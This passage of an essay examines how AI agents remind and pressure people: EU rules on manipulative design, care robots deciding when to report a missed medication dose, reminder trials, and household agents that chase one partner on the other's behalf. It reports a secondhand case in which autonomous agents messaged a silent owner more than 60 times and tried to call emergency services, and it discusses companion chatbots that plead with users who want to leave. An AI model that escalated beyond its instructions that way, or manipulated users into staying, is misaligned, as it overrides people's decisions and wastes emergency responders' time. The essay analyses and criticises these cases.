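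In the European Union, Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially distort their ability to decide freely. It also lets the European Commission issue guidelines on particular practices, including repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made. The article probably doesn't apply to the tenth reminder, though the reminder fits that description well. According to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026), Article 25 covers only online platforms and excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law covers. An online platform, such as a social network or marketplace, spreads its users' content to the public, which a private agent normally doesn't do.

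The EU's AI Act covers AI systems in general. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans a system if it meets all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
- She therefore makes a decision that she wouldn't otherwise have made.
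- That decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Because the effect is enough, a company can break the rule without intending to distort anyone's behaviour. The last condition, harm, is the hardest to meet. The invented message about the sister could satisfy the first three conditions, but an unnecessary birthday call harms nobody. The tenth reminder would probably fail an earlier condition, because the user remains well informed. The Commission's guidelines recognise physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and harm can build up over time. A companion that pleads with a lonely user every night for a year is therefore more likely to break the rule than one that kept somebody for an extra minute.

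*Addictive Design and Digital Platforms*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), points to a related ban on AI systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. That ban, too, applies only where the harm is significant.

Consumer law sets a lower bar. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive already bans persistent and unwanted solicitations by phone, email and similar means, except where national law allows such contact to enforce a contract. The exception protects a creditor who keeps writing about a debt, but it doesn't settle whether the debtor's own agent should also press the debtor to pay. *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* argues that courts should read the directive as forbidding designs that use data and behavioural traits to keep people online. If that is right, some companion apps may already be breaking the law.

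On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the directive with a Digital Fairness Act. The proposal is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to take positions on it. Article 10 would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every business that deals with consumers online. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in the most serious cross-border cases.

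The proposal would also blacklist ten practices, making them illegal in all circumstances, with no need to prove harm. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, reports that the list includes repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision. This could matter for companion apps. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, note that continuing to use a service would expressly count as a "transactional decision", the kind that consumer law protects. Deciding to stop presumably counts too. If so, a user who types "I'm going to head off now" has made such a decision, and a chatbot that keeps pleading is trying to reverse it. A single plea might not count as repeated.

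Article 17 deals with addictive design. According to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026), the term had never appeared in the operative parts of EU legislation before this proposal and another on children's safety. Article 17 covers autoplay, endless scrolling and some AI interactions. Eastmoney's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), which summarises press reports on a draft, mentions systems that prolong conversations by simulating human relationships.

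Companies would mostly just have to provide an off switch for these features. The Commission considered having attention-maximising features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, of the digital rights group EDRi, objects that this leaves users to protect themselves, and fears that companies will use the switch to defend manipulation. She is right about companion apps, because the user most likely to give in to "I need you!" is probably lonely, up late and unlikely to look through the settings first. If pleading were off by default, people who enjoy a clingy character could still turn it on.

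The proposal fits personal agents less well. It protects people as consumers, so an employee pressured by her employer's agent would need other rules. The blacklist also probably wouldn't cover the tenth reminder about a sister's birthday, because calling her isn't a commercial decision. The invented message is more likely to be illegal, because Article 10 forbids interfaces likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". But that article would apply only if courts accept that a message from an agent is part of an interface.

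## Medication reminders and the decision to tell someone else

A medication reminder normally serves the person who gets it, whereas a companion app's pleading serves the app's maker. Taking the medicine is also usually the person's plan rather than an obligation. When reminders fail, it is hard to decide whether the agent should tell someone else, such as a nurse or a daughter, who might be able to prevent harm. Researchers have worked on this question since the 2000s, mostly for care robots.

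### The Andersons' robot

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, considered a robot that reminds a care home resident to take her medicine. If she doesn't take it, the robot can wait, remind her again, or notify an overseer such as her doctor. She may come to harm if it waits, but notifying the doctor interferes with a decision about her own body.

The Andersons drew on the biomedical ethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and gave the robot three duties: to see that the patient gets the benefit of the medicine, to prevent harm, and to respect the patient's autonomy. These duties are "prima facie", meaning each one binds unless another outweighs it. Philosophy Now's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* explains that the Andersons want a fixed principle to settle such conflicts because people otherwise tend to stress whichever duty suits them. For instance,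 a nurse at the end of a long shift might use respect for autonomy as an excuse not to persist with a difficult resident.

EthEl, the Andersons' prototype from the late 2000s, turns the duties into numbers. A doctor enters the time the medicine is due, the most harm that missing it could do, and how many hours that harm would take to occur. The doctor also enters the most good the medicine could do and how many hours until that good is lost. The program scores "some" harm as 1 and "considerable" harm as 2.

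Suppose a dose is due at noon, and missing it would do considerable harm, which counts as 2 points, within eight hours. EthEl spreads the harm evenly over that time, so the harm at stake grows by 0.25 points an hour and reaches 1 point at four o'clock. If 1 point is enough to justify notifying the doctor, the robot can remind the resident until then but must notify the doctor at four. If the same harm would take 24 hours to arrive, the robot has until midnight.

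The Andersons used a learning program to find the rule for comparing the duties. They gave it a handful of cases in which they thought the right answer was clear, and it searched for a rule that fitted them all. In one case, the patient doesn't want her medicine now and it would only make her a little more comfortable, so the robot shouldn't notify anyone. The resulting rule lets the robot override a patient's decision when accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would make her lose a large benefit, but not when she would lose only a small one.

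That rule is sensible, but its results depend mostly on the figures the doctor enters. If a cautious doctor enters "considerable" for every pill, the robot will report residents early and often. The rule also leaves out the resident's reasons for refusing. She may be refusing because the pill made her sick yesterday, which the doctor would want to know, or because another doctor told her to stop taking it.

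*Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson's article for Scientific American, presents a first demonstration of a robot that uses such a principle to decide how often to remind a patient. Slides hosted by Internet2 (2017) describe a later version that must also keep its battery charged and check on people who haven't moved for a long time. It can warn a patient before it notifies anyone else. On respect for autonomy, a reminder scores 0, a warning −1 and a notification −2.

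A rival proposal, *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, replaces the list with a single duty to "satisfice expected welfare", which means securing an outcome that is good enough for the people affected, though not necessarily the best. This avoids ranking duties, but the resident's refusal then matters only to the extent that ignoring it would make her worse off. The Andersons' robot counts her refusal separately, but it still treats her will as one consideration among several, as the first of the two chatbots in the discussion of Groll did.

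### A robot with adjustable values

Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, revisit the Andersons' dilemma with a simulated robot. Separate settings control how much it favours the resident's autonomy, how much it favours her wellbeing, and how much risk it will accept. By default, the robot must report a resident who acknowledges a reminder and then doesn't take the medicine. It may break that rule if similar cases judged by an experienced care worker support doing so and the result is consistent with its settings.

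When a resident misses a dose, the robot can remind her again, report her to a care worker at once, or record the missed dose and move on. On a scale from −1 to 1, recording scores 0.5 for autonomy and reporting scores −0.7. Each further reminder scores 0.1 lower, so the seventh scores −0.7, the same as reporting her. This is much better than a scale that ignores the effect of reminders on autonomy. Few people would agree on exactly how many reminders are as bad as one report, but a designer has to choose a number, and it is better to write it down where others can object to it.

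Wellbeing depends on the medicine. For a first missed dose, the formula gives these scores:

| Medicine | Record: autonomy | Record: wellbeing | Report: autonomy | Report: wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Blood pressure pill | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.7 | 0.8 |
| Insulin | 0.5 | −0.95 | −0.7 | 0.95 |

Adding these values gives a rough sense of the balance, though the robot doesn't simply add them. For the painkiller, recording totals 0 and reporting −0.2, so recording scores higher. Reporting scores higher for the other two, with 0.1 against −0.3 for the blood pressure pill and 0.25 against −0.45 for insulin. The care worker gave the same three answers.

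The simulation runs in steps instead of hours. The resident gets a reminder and snoozes it, and the robot waits three steps before it follows up. She acknowledges the follow-up, the robot watches for two steps, and she takes nothing. At step 10 the robot must choose what to do. If it reminds her again, she does the same thing, and it faces the choice once more around step 19. Ramanayake and Nallur ran this with four combinations of settings. Three of the cases came out as follows:

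| Case | Autonomy first, cautious | Autonomy first, takes risks | Mixed | Wellbeing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painkiller, first missed dose | Keeps reminding | Records it after more reminders | Records it after more reminders | Reminds again, then reports |
| Painkiller, two doses already missed | Keeps reminding | Records it after one more reminder | Keeps reminding | Reports at once |
| Insulin, first missed dose | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once | Reports at once |

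The robot in the first column was supposed to give the most weight to the resident's autonomy, but it nagged her endlessly about a painkiller. It rated recording the dose as too risky and reporting it as too intrusive, so it could only keep reminding her. A company could easily build a personal agent with the same fault by forbidding it both to give up and to tell anyone. An agent needs permission to stop reminding its user about a missed dose.

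Ramanayake and Nallur asked two ethicists to score each robot's behaviour from 1 to 5, taking the robot's character into account. The ethicists gave the insulin reports 4s and 5s. For the endless reminders after two missed painkillers, they gave the cautious robot two 3s and the mixed one a 3 and a 2, although both robots did the same thing. The scores therefore partly measure whether a robot stayed in character, not only whether it treated the resident well.

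Recording a skipped dose is also less private than it sounds, because an offsite care worker reviews the log several times a week. A resident who skips a painkiller on Monday may have to explain why on Thursday. If she doesn't know about the reviews, recording the skipped dose amounts to reporting her without her knowledge, only with a delay.

Ramanayake and Nallur expect care homes to choose the settings. One home might want a robot that promotes autonomy boldly, and another might want a more careful one. This makes the robot easier to adapt than EthEl, but someone else still decides how much the resident's refusal should count. *Machine Ethics in Care* considers a different approach, in which a care robot acts as a "moral avatar" of its user and applies her values instead of the institution's. A personal agent could do this fairly simply by asking her, when no dose is overdue, which medicines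 she wants it to press her about.

### A ladder for each rule

De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, write the steps as rules instead of using scores. Their robot helps patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre follow a diet and an exercise programme. If a patient does fewer repetitions than planned, the robot encourages her. If it has already done so, it asks on its screen how she is and what she would like, such as a longer rest. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it tells her the session is suspended and alerts a nurse.

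After one attempt to encourage the patient, the robot stops pushing and asks. PITCH, the agent that negotiated with a student over a migraine, lacked this second step. None of the nine rules has the robot call a nurse merely because a patient declines an exercise or a meal. The robot alerts the nurse to low blood sugar, an injury, an overheated room or a patient it can't wake, all of which she would need to know about even if every patient always complied.

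Written rules are also easier to inspect for mistakes. At mealtimes, the robot reminds a patient who isn't ready to eat. If she is asleep, it has five minutes to wake her gently before it alerts a nurse. If she is in REM sleep, it leaves her asleep and informs the nurse. If she is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), it alerts the nurse. But the program checks each exception only when the one before it applies. Read literally, the rules trigger the hypoglycaemia alert only if the patient is in REM sleep, so a patient who is awake and at risk gets only a reminder to eat.

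In discussing the exercise rule, De Sanctis and colleagues say that the robot's main program should handle severe problems, and that program may catch this case too. It would still be safer for the agent to check for danger first, so that it can raise an alarm without having to finish its polite reminders.

### What residents, relatives and staff want

For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) ran two focus groups and interviewed 23 people at a home for the elderly who would have to live or work with such a robot: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. The robot would remind residents of therapy appointments and walk them to the therapy room, so the stakes were lower than with insulin.

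Everyone agreed that a resident may refuse to go. But caregivers, therapists, relatives and bystanders all wanted the robot to try to motivate her before accepting her refusal, which the residents, as a group, didn't ask for. One therapist said, "We always try to motivate the residents at least twice", and added that staff have to sense when two more sentences might help and when there is no chance. The therapist doubted that a robot could pick up such nuances. Two relatives wanted the robot to be polite but show some authority. Residents, by contrast, understood respect as recognising their rights and letting them use them.

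A sample of five residents is only suggestive, and not mentioning something isn't the same as opposing it. Still, as one would expect, the people who want the robot to apply pressure are the ones who wouldn't be subject to it.

Therapists also wanted the robot to notify them of refusals. Zhong and Schmiedel present this as a compromise, because the robot accepts the resident's decision and staff can still step in. It may seem like less of a compromise to the resident if she refuses the robot and a therapist arrives ten minutes later to try again. The therapist does need to know that she isn't coming to her appointment, as a dentist would, but doesn't need to know her reasons, her mood or anything else she told the robot.

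Some residents expected a lot of secrecy, and one was convinced that anything said to the robot would "remain confidential". Caregivers generally agreed, but made an exception for residents' physical and psychological condition, which includes most of what a resident might want to keep private. Zhong and Schmiedel warn that residents could start to feel that staff are watching them through the robot.

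*Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 248 publications, reports the argument that a robot can be better for privacy than a human carer because it has no personal involvement. The argument has some merit, since many people would rather have a machine than a neighbour see them struggle with their pills. But the advantage lasts only as long as the machine does not share what it observes.

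Older people don't always put autonomy first, though. The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper proposed a framework for care robots that ranks autonomy above even safety, then put cases of conflict to focus groups of older people and carers in several countries. According to Zhong and Schmiedel's summary, participants agreed with the ranking except where safety was at risk. That exception covers the hardest medication cases, but it doesn't specify how large a risk must be to override autonomy. Zhong and Schmiedel also cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which caregivers and medical staff, but no patients, considered a case much like the Andersons' and came to similar decisions.

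### Whether the reminders work

Two large American trials suggest that reminders don't reliably get people to take their medicine. If they did, the question of telling someone else would seldom come up.

The REMIND trial, published in 2017, covered 53,480 people aged 18 to 64 who had been filling their prescriptions irregularly. Participants received one of three cheap devices in the mail (a pillbox, a bottle cap with a digital timer, or a strip with a switch to flip after each dose), while a control group received nothing. Over the next year, about 15% to 16% of those with chronic illnesses had enough medicine to take it properly, and the devices made no significant difference. However, none of the devices sent messages, and people may not have used them.

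The NUDGE trial, published in December 2024, tested something closer to what an agent does. Its 9,501 patients took medicines for heart and circulatory conditions and were at least a week late refilling a prescription. Some got plain text reminders, some got texts written using behavioural science, some got those texts plus a simple chatbot that asked what was stopping them, and the rest got no texts. After a year, patients who got texts had enough medicine for 62% to 63% of days, compared with about 61% for those who got none. The main comparison was not statistically significant. The behavioural texts, with or without the chatbot, did little better than the plain ones.

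Both trials counted refills, which don't show whether patients took the medicine. They also chose people who were already missing medicine, who are harder to help than someone like Luke, the heart patient who is glad of his doctor's texts. A personal agent might do better because it can time its message to the dose. But if forgetting were the main reason these patients went without, the texts should have done more. People also skip medicine because of its cost, its side effects or doubts about whether they need it, and another reminder doesn't address these reasons. Asking "Is something putting you off taking it?" is a better second message than repeating the first.

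A repeated reminder can even be dangerous, because most personal agents, unlike the care robots, can't see whether the user has taken the pill. If she took it at noon and didn't reply, a message at one saying "Time for your pill" might lead her to take another. The agent should ask whether she has taken it.

### Two agents and a silent owner

On 5 October 2026, CINA Radio's *I Love You* (2026) reposted a two-sentence summary of a story from the Indian broadcaster NDTV. In the story, an AI researcher fell ill and went to bed without telling the autonomous agents running on the researcher's machine. Over six hours around midnight, the agents searched local files, sent more than 60 direct messages and tried to call emergency services.

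The summary doesn't name the researcher or the agents, quote any message except perhaps in its headline, or explain how the attempted call failed. It also doesn't say what instructions the agents had. That matters because an owner who had told them to raise the alarm if they lost contact would have little reason to complain. A journalist chose the word "panicked" in the headline. Because the account is secondhand, it is best treated as an example of what such agents could do.

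More than 60 messages in six hours is about one every six minutes. The first few are easy to defend, because silence isn't a refusal. But the agents could learn almost nothing from the later ones. If the owner was asleep with the phone off, that explained the sixtieth silence as well as the second. The attempted call suggests that the agents nonetheless counted each silence as new evidence.

An owner's silence is more alarming the less often it happens when nothing is wrong, so silence in mid-afternoon is more worrying than silence after midnight. As an invented example, suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the owner is too ill to answer during any six-hour stretch. If they are silent from midnight to six on 95% of ordinary nights, a silent night raises the chance of an emergency only to about 1 in 9,500. If they are normally silent for a whole afternoon only once in a hundred days,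 a silent afternoon raises it to about 1 in 100, which is high enough to justify phoning a flatmate.

The owner really was ill, but unless the agents had some other sign of it, they were right only by luck. They would have sent the same 60 messages to an owner who had gone to bed early, and an emergency dispatcher who takes a call about that owner has less time for somebody having a stroke.

### When to tell someone

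A personal agent might remind a user who lives alone to take her prescribed painkiller, blood pressure pill and insulin, and she might not confirm taking any of them. Whether the agent should tell someone depends on what missing each dose would do, what she has said, and what she agreed to beforehand.

The painkiller is simple. If she is in pain, she will notice without help, and the agent should drop the subject.

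Missing one dose of a blood pressure pill is seldom an emergency, so the agent has time to ask the user why she missed it. If she says the pills make her dizzy, the agent can help by offering to write to her doctor, with her approval. If she says she has stopped taking them and doesn't want to discuss it, she has made a decision about her own body as a competent adult. Telling her daughter would be escalation. Her daughter has no more right to the information than a neighbour does, and her employer has even less.

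Insulin is a harder case because delay can kill. Buchanan and Brock argued that the more dangerous a refusal is, the more certain we should be that the person is able to make that decision. An agent can't easily judge this from a few lines of text. Going without insulin can itself cause confusion, so a refusal at bedtime may deserve less trust than one at breakfast. This gives the agent a good reason to contact a nurse or daughter, whose role should be to find out whether the user is safe and understands what she is doing. If she understands and still refuses, the agent should not keep sending people until she takes the injection.

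It is better to settle most of this in advance. When the user sets up the reminders, the agent can ask, "If you miss your insulin and I can't reach you, whom should I call, and after how long?" She might name her sister and say two hours. If she then leaves a reminder for her lunchtime dose unanswered for two hours, calling her sister follows her own instruction and is not a betrayal. The agent should still warn her first: "I'll call your sister at three unless I hear from you." This would be a threat if she hadn't agreed to the call, but here it gives her a last chance to reply that she is fine.

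If the user never agreed to let the agent contact anyone, it should do so only when it has good evidence of serious and fairly immediate danger, such as a glucose sensor reading far outside the safe range, and she doesn't respond or seems confused. An unanswered text at midnight is not enough. The agent should first contact whoever can check on her soonest, and call emergency services only if there are signs that she is in danger now. It can ask her sister for help without mentioning missed doses: "She hasn't answered since noon and may need help. Could you look in on her?" When the user is well enough to read it, the agent should tell her whom it contacted and what it wrote, so that she can change the arrangement or end it.

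## Agents that remind one partner on behalf of the other

A care robot contacts a relative only after something has gone wrong, but some household agents involve one from the start. One partner assigns a task, and the software keeps reminding the other until it is done. This can be a relief to the partner who used to do the nagging, but the other partner may then face pressure from an agent he didn't choose, over a task he never agreed to.

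### What the software offers

FamilyAgent, an AI assistant for households, is advertised as a way to remind one partner on behalf of the other. In *5 Ways to Stop Nagging Your Partner (Let AI Do It)*, a post on the company's blog, Wilson (2024) suggests telling the agent, "Remind Alex about booking the car service every Monday until it's done," and then never mentioning the car again. If Alex does nothing, the agent escalates. Wilson recommends "escalation chains" for medicines, bills and legal deadlines, but doesn't say who or what comes next in the chain. A shared dashboard shows both partners which tasks are still open.

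The post makes strong claims with little evidence. Wilson says people complete significantly more tasks when reminded by a neutral source, such as an app, than by another person, but he cites no study. He also says that the Gottman Institute, which studies relationships, counts nagging among the "Four Horsemen" that predict a break-up, but the four are criticism, contempt, defensiveness and stonewalling. The only other evidence is one satisfied customer, Rachel K., whose husband now goes to his medical appointments.

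Wilson's example of a neutral reminder begins, "You asked to be reminded about the car insurance renewal". Alex didn't ask to be reminded about the car service, so the same wording would be false in a reminder to him. An honest reminder would name the partner who asked for it, and naming her would bring back some of the "baggage" that Wilson wants to remove.

Agents can be involved in a couple's chores in other ways. One scenario in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (2025), a study of adults with and without cognitive impairment, has an agent remind a woman to remind her husband to exercise, which leaves the nagging to her. The families in *Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) imagined a manager that organises chores and a "family therapist" that helps relatives talk to each other. Such agents are getting easier to set up. The founder of a business that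 teaches mothers to use AI told Axios that the barriers of cost and technical knowledge are "next to nothing" (*AI moves into family life*, 2026).

### Who keeps track of the house

In a 2019 study based on interviews with the members of 35 couples, the sociologist Allison Daminger divided a household's mental work into four parts: anticipating needs, identifying ways to meet them, choosing one, and monitoring the results. Women did more of this work overall, especially the anticipating and monitoring, while couples shared the decisions about equally. A wife might notice in March that summer camps are filling up, choose one with her husband in April, and keep checking in May whether he has sent the form. The New Yorker's *The A.I. Gender Gap Meets the Parenting Gender Gap* (2026) describes a survey of more than 2,000 American parents that introduced the term "gendered cognitive stickiness"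 for this pattern.

An agent could take over much of May. Altman and Humberd (2023) see reducing this mental load as a particular promise of household AI, and Slaughter and Patel Thompson (2024) hope that an assistant would leave caregivers more time and energy for empathy and creativity. Fairness is another argument for such an agent. If a man does his chores only when his wife reminds him, each chore he takes on gives her the smaller chore of reminding him. When the agent reminds him instead, his forgetting mostly burdens him, because the reminders interrupt his evening.

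Daminger herself expects less from AI. In her newsletter, she contrasts the Manager, who decides what is worth doing and to what standard, with the Helper, who carries out tasks on request. She thinks AI could be "the best Helper ever" but shouldn't become the Manager, because managing a family depends on understanding and caring about the people in it. She also points out that handing over mental work creates more of it. She could tell an assistant never to book meetings before 11 a.m., but then she would have to explain every exception.

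The same is true of the instruction about Alex's car. By the time his partner gives it, she has noticed that the car needs a service, chosen Alex for the job and decided how often to remind him. She is still managing the household, though with less unpleasantness. Axios' *AI is triaging mothers' hidden labor* suggests that such assistants might "let male partners off the hook". This complaint applies less to an agent that chases Alex than to one that quietly books the service on his partner's behalf, but Alex still doesn't have to notice anything himself.

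Standards may also rise. Jessica Winter, who wrote the New Yorker article, draws on the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *More Work for Mother* (1983), which argued that appliances made housework less exhausting without giving housewives much more free time. Families with washing machines came to expect cleaner clothes. Easier reminders could raise expectations too. Few people would bring up an untidy spice rack on four evenings in a row, because nagging is tiresome and it is embarrassing to hear oneself do it, but they could tell an agent to do it in a single sentence.

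### What pressure does between partners

Psychologists call partners' attempts to change each other's health habits "social control". The main meta-analysis is *Influence in Relationships* (Craddock and colleagues, 2015). *How Do People Experience and Respond to Social Control From Their Partner?* (Scholz, Stadler and colleagues, 2021) summarises its results. Encouragement, which includes discussion, compliments and reminders, was moderately associated with healthier behaviour and with feeling better. Pressure, such as making a partner feel guilty, was moderately associated with feeling worse and had no association with behaviour. However, *Effectiveness of Smartphone-Based Dyadic Interventions to Increase Physical Activity in Romantic Couples* (Höhener, Tobias and colleagues, 2026) describes the same meta-analysis as linking pressure to worse behaviour.

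Most of that research compared different people at a single point in time. Scholz and colleagues instead had people in Switzerland keep diaries for three or four weeks, to compare each person's days with one another. The smokers had all tried to quit and relapsed, and the overweight adults wanted to exercise more. The table gives the figures for pressure in standard deviations, so 0.30 means that when pressure rose one standard deviation above a person's usual level, doing the opposite rose by 0.30 standard deviations.

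| Who kept the diary | Days with more encouragement | Pressure and doing the opposite | Pressure and hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 smokers with a non-smoking partner | 5% fewer cigarettes | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| 60 men whose partner also smoked | 4% fewer cigarettes | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 59 women whose partner also smoked | No clear change | No clear change | 0.16 |
| 120 overweight adults | Slightly more exercise | 0.14 | 0.11 |

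More pressure was never associated with less smoking or more exercise. The effects were mostly small, but the pressure was also mild, averaging about 1.1 on a scale from 1 ("never today") to 4 ("frequently today"). Nearly all the effects had disappeared by the next day.

A newer diary study, *Does preference for self‐reliance moderate associations of health‐related social control* (Küng, Bierbauer and colleagues, 2026), found the same pattern in 137 heart patients and 71 people trying to quit smoking. It measured pressure from a partner, friend or relative on a six-point scale. Each extra point raised the odds that a person, more than usual, did the opposite of what the other wanted, by 83% among the patients and 154% among the smokers. This was rare, so for an average person the chance rose from roughly 2% to 3.5% among the patients and from 4% to 9% among the smokers.

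None of this proves that pressure causes defiance, since a woman may nag her husband about smoking because she has just caught him at it. A man may also accept pressure about chores more readily than pressure about smoking, because somebody else has to do the dishes he leaves, whereas he can reply that his lungs are his own business.

The results on hiding matter most for an agent that keeps messaging people "until it's done", because tapping "done" is the easiest way to stop the messages. If Alex taps it without calling the mechanic, his partner sees a finished task on the dashboard and stops thinking about the car, which leaves her less well informed than when she had to ask him.

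Nagging also seems to be unpleasant for the person who does it. In *Health-related social control in overweight romantic couples* (2025), Küng, Berli and colleagues followed 99 couples for two weeks. On days when one partner pressed the other to exercise, the partner who did the pressing felt worse, and the other was no more active. This supports Wilson's promise of relief, but it also suggests that people might nag more once they are relieved of the discomfort, because discomfort is one of the things that hold them back.

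### The same words from a partner or a machine

Wilson's main claim is that people take a reminder better from software than from a partner. The closest test is a Swiss trial with 121 overweight couples, which Berli, Stadler and colleagues (2016) report in *Action control in dyads*. One person in each couple was to become more active. About half of these people wrote down their own exercise goals and then got ten text messages over two weeks. Some got the messages from an automated system, and others got the same messages from their partner with a personal greeting. *A Dyadic Action Control Trial in Overweight and Obese Couples (DYACTIC)*, the trial's protocol, gives an example that includes the question "which of the planned activities have you already carried out today?" and ends "Love, Regula".

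People who got messages had a 36.5% chance of meeting the daily exercise target, compared with 23% for those who got only a leaflet, but the two groups' total minutes of activity hardly differed. Who sent the messages made no clear difference. In *Long-Term and Transfer Effects of an Action Control Intervention in Overweight Couples*, Berli and Scholz (2021) found no effect six months later.

So software did about as well as a loving partner, which is some support for FamilyAgent but not the advantage that Wilson claims. Only about 30 people got each kind of message, so the trial could have missed a fair-sized difference. More importantly, these people had chosen their own goals, and the automated messages came from researchers. Nobody got an automated message because their partner wanted something done, so the trial doesn't show how Alex would react.

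Two other findings suggest that he might not react well. In the 2026 diary study, encouragement seemed to work better when it came from a romantic partner, while pressure did no good whoever applied it. That comparison was exploratory, but if it holds, a couple who hand their reminders to software could lose the benefits of encouragement and keep the harms of pressure. Also, some people got angry at the companion chatbot Jessie even though they knew they were talking to a machine.

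An app can also help partners support each other, instead of standing in for one of them. Höhener and colleagues tried this with 38 cohabiting couples in which both partners wanted to exercise more. The partners first discussed how and when each would like support. Every Sunday they planned the week together, and on some days the app prompted them to help each other. Participants were active for about six more minutes a day than in the weeks without the programme. The pilot was small, but everyone in it had agreed to the goal, the app and the kind of help.

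### Who may demand it

Suppose Omar has promised his partner, Nina, that he will book their car's inspection by Friday. His brother can tell him that booking it would be sensible, but only Nina can insist on it, since he made the promise to her. Philosophers call this standing, the right to demand that a particular person do a particular thing, or to rebuke them for not doing it.

In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Stephen Darwall illustrates the idea with somebody standing on your foot. You could tell him that it hurts, which is a reason anyone could give him. You could also demand that he move, because you have authority over who stands on your foot, and this demand makes him answerable to you. Margaret Gilbert traces such authority to joint commitment. If two people agree to go for a walk together, either may rebuke the other for striding ahead, and neither can call off the commitment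 alone. She understands promises in a similar way. On her account, Nina may demand the booking because she and Omar settled it between them.

People often delegate part of this authority. When a landlord has a letting agency ask for the rent, the tenant can't refuse to pay on the grounds that he owes the agency nothing. Nina doesn't need Omar's permission to send a messenger either. An AI agent that writes, "Nina asked me to remind you that you promised to book the inspection by Friday," is passing on a demand she is entitled to make.

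When Nina asks an agent to remind Omar of his promise to her "until it's done", she delegates the decision to keep pressing him as well as the message. Nina could release Omar from the promise, give him another week or accept an excuse, but an agent that can only repeat the demand will keep making it after she would have dropped it. To avoid this, the agent should take Omar's answer back to her, if he agrees, and stay quiet until she replies.

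Rebukes are harder to delegate than reminders. When Nina tells Omar off, he can apologise to her, or point out that she forgot the dentist last month. Wilson advertises that a reminder from an AI has "No history", which is an advantage for a reminder. But a rebuke from an AI with no history leaves Omar with nobody to apologise to or argue with, so if Nina is hurt, she should tell him herself.

Omar promised to book an inspection, but he may not have agreed to have an agent supervise him while he did it. If he didn't, Nina can have the agent pass on one message, but she can't sign him up for the rest of what an agent does, such as reading his calendar, writing to him at work or keeping a record of his replies.

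### Two couples

Nina and Omar go through the week together on Sunday. He takes the car inspection and she takes the school forms. They agree that the agent will remind each of them the day before a task is due and again on the day, and that either can switch it off. On Thursday it reminds Omar, who answers, "The mechanic is away until Tuesday." The agent asks whether it may tell Nina. He says yes, she replies that Tuesday is fine, and the agent doesn't mention the car again until then.

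Omar had agreed only to two reminders. If he had answered "stop", the agent should have stopped, as it should for a user who has asked for help with her own tax return. He would still owe Nina the booking, and she could bring it up at dinner.

Lena and Paul have no such arrangement. Lena wants the attic cleared before her parents visit, and Paul thinks it can wait until spring. She tells the agent to remind him every evening until he does it. The first message is, "The attic still needs clearing." The word "still" implies that Paul already owes her this, but he never promised to do it, so Lena and her agent have no promise to enforce.

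If Paul does far less than half of the housework, Lena can fairly demand that he do more, because people who share a home owe each other a fair share of the work whether or not they have promised it. But that complaint is about the whole division of labour, and it doesn't entitle her to choose one task, such as clearing the attic this week, and have software keep reminding him to do it. The agent can pass on one request: "Lena would like you to clear the attic before Saturday. Will you do it, or would you rather talk to her about it?" If he says no, the agent should drop the subject.

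Someone who is happy to leave the work to his partner could exploit this rule by never agreeing to anything. A list of who did what last month would probably help Lena more than nightly messages, since she could show it to Paul when they argue about the work.

### When chasing becomes control

If Lena suspects that Paul is tapping "done" for tasks he hasn't finished, she may want proof, such as a photograph of the attic or, for errands, his phone's location. Such proof makes the dashboard more accurate, but it also turns the reminder into surveillance. The questionnaire in the study of 99 couples classed trying to monitor a partner's exercise as pressure, along with making the partner feel guilty and withholding affection.

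Abusers often use housework to control their partners. In *Coercive Control* (2007), the sociologist Evan Stark described men who regulate how their partners cook, clean, dress and look after the children. An agent that assigns chores, times how long the partner takes to finish them and reports delays could do much of this for an abuser, even while he is at work.

Abusers seldom need special technology. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed and colleagues, 2018) drew on 89 people, both survivors of abuse and professionals who work with them, and found that many abusers used the ordinary features of a device or account that they owned or could log in to. Rahul Chatterjee and colleagues found in the same year that most of the apps they identified as usable for spying on a partner had a legitimate purpose, such as finding a lost phone or keeping track of a child. A household agent would fit this pattern.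 An instruction such as "Remind her every hour until it's done" may be a joke in one home and a threat in another, and the agent can't tell which from the words alone.

An agent can't rely on the consent of the partner it reminds, because a frightened person will tap "I agree". Gilbert holds that even an agreement made under duress creates a joint commitment, but not that a person must always keep it. Darwall holds that a threat gives nobody the authority to demand anything. An agent's designer should follow Darwall, since an abuser could easily collect agreements from a frightened partner.

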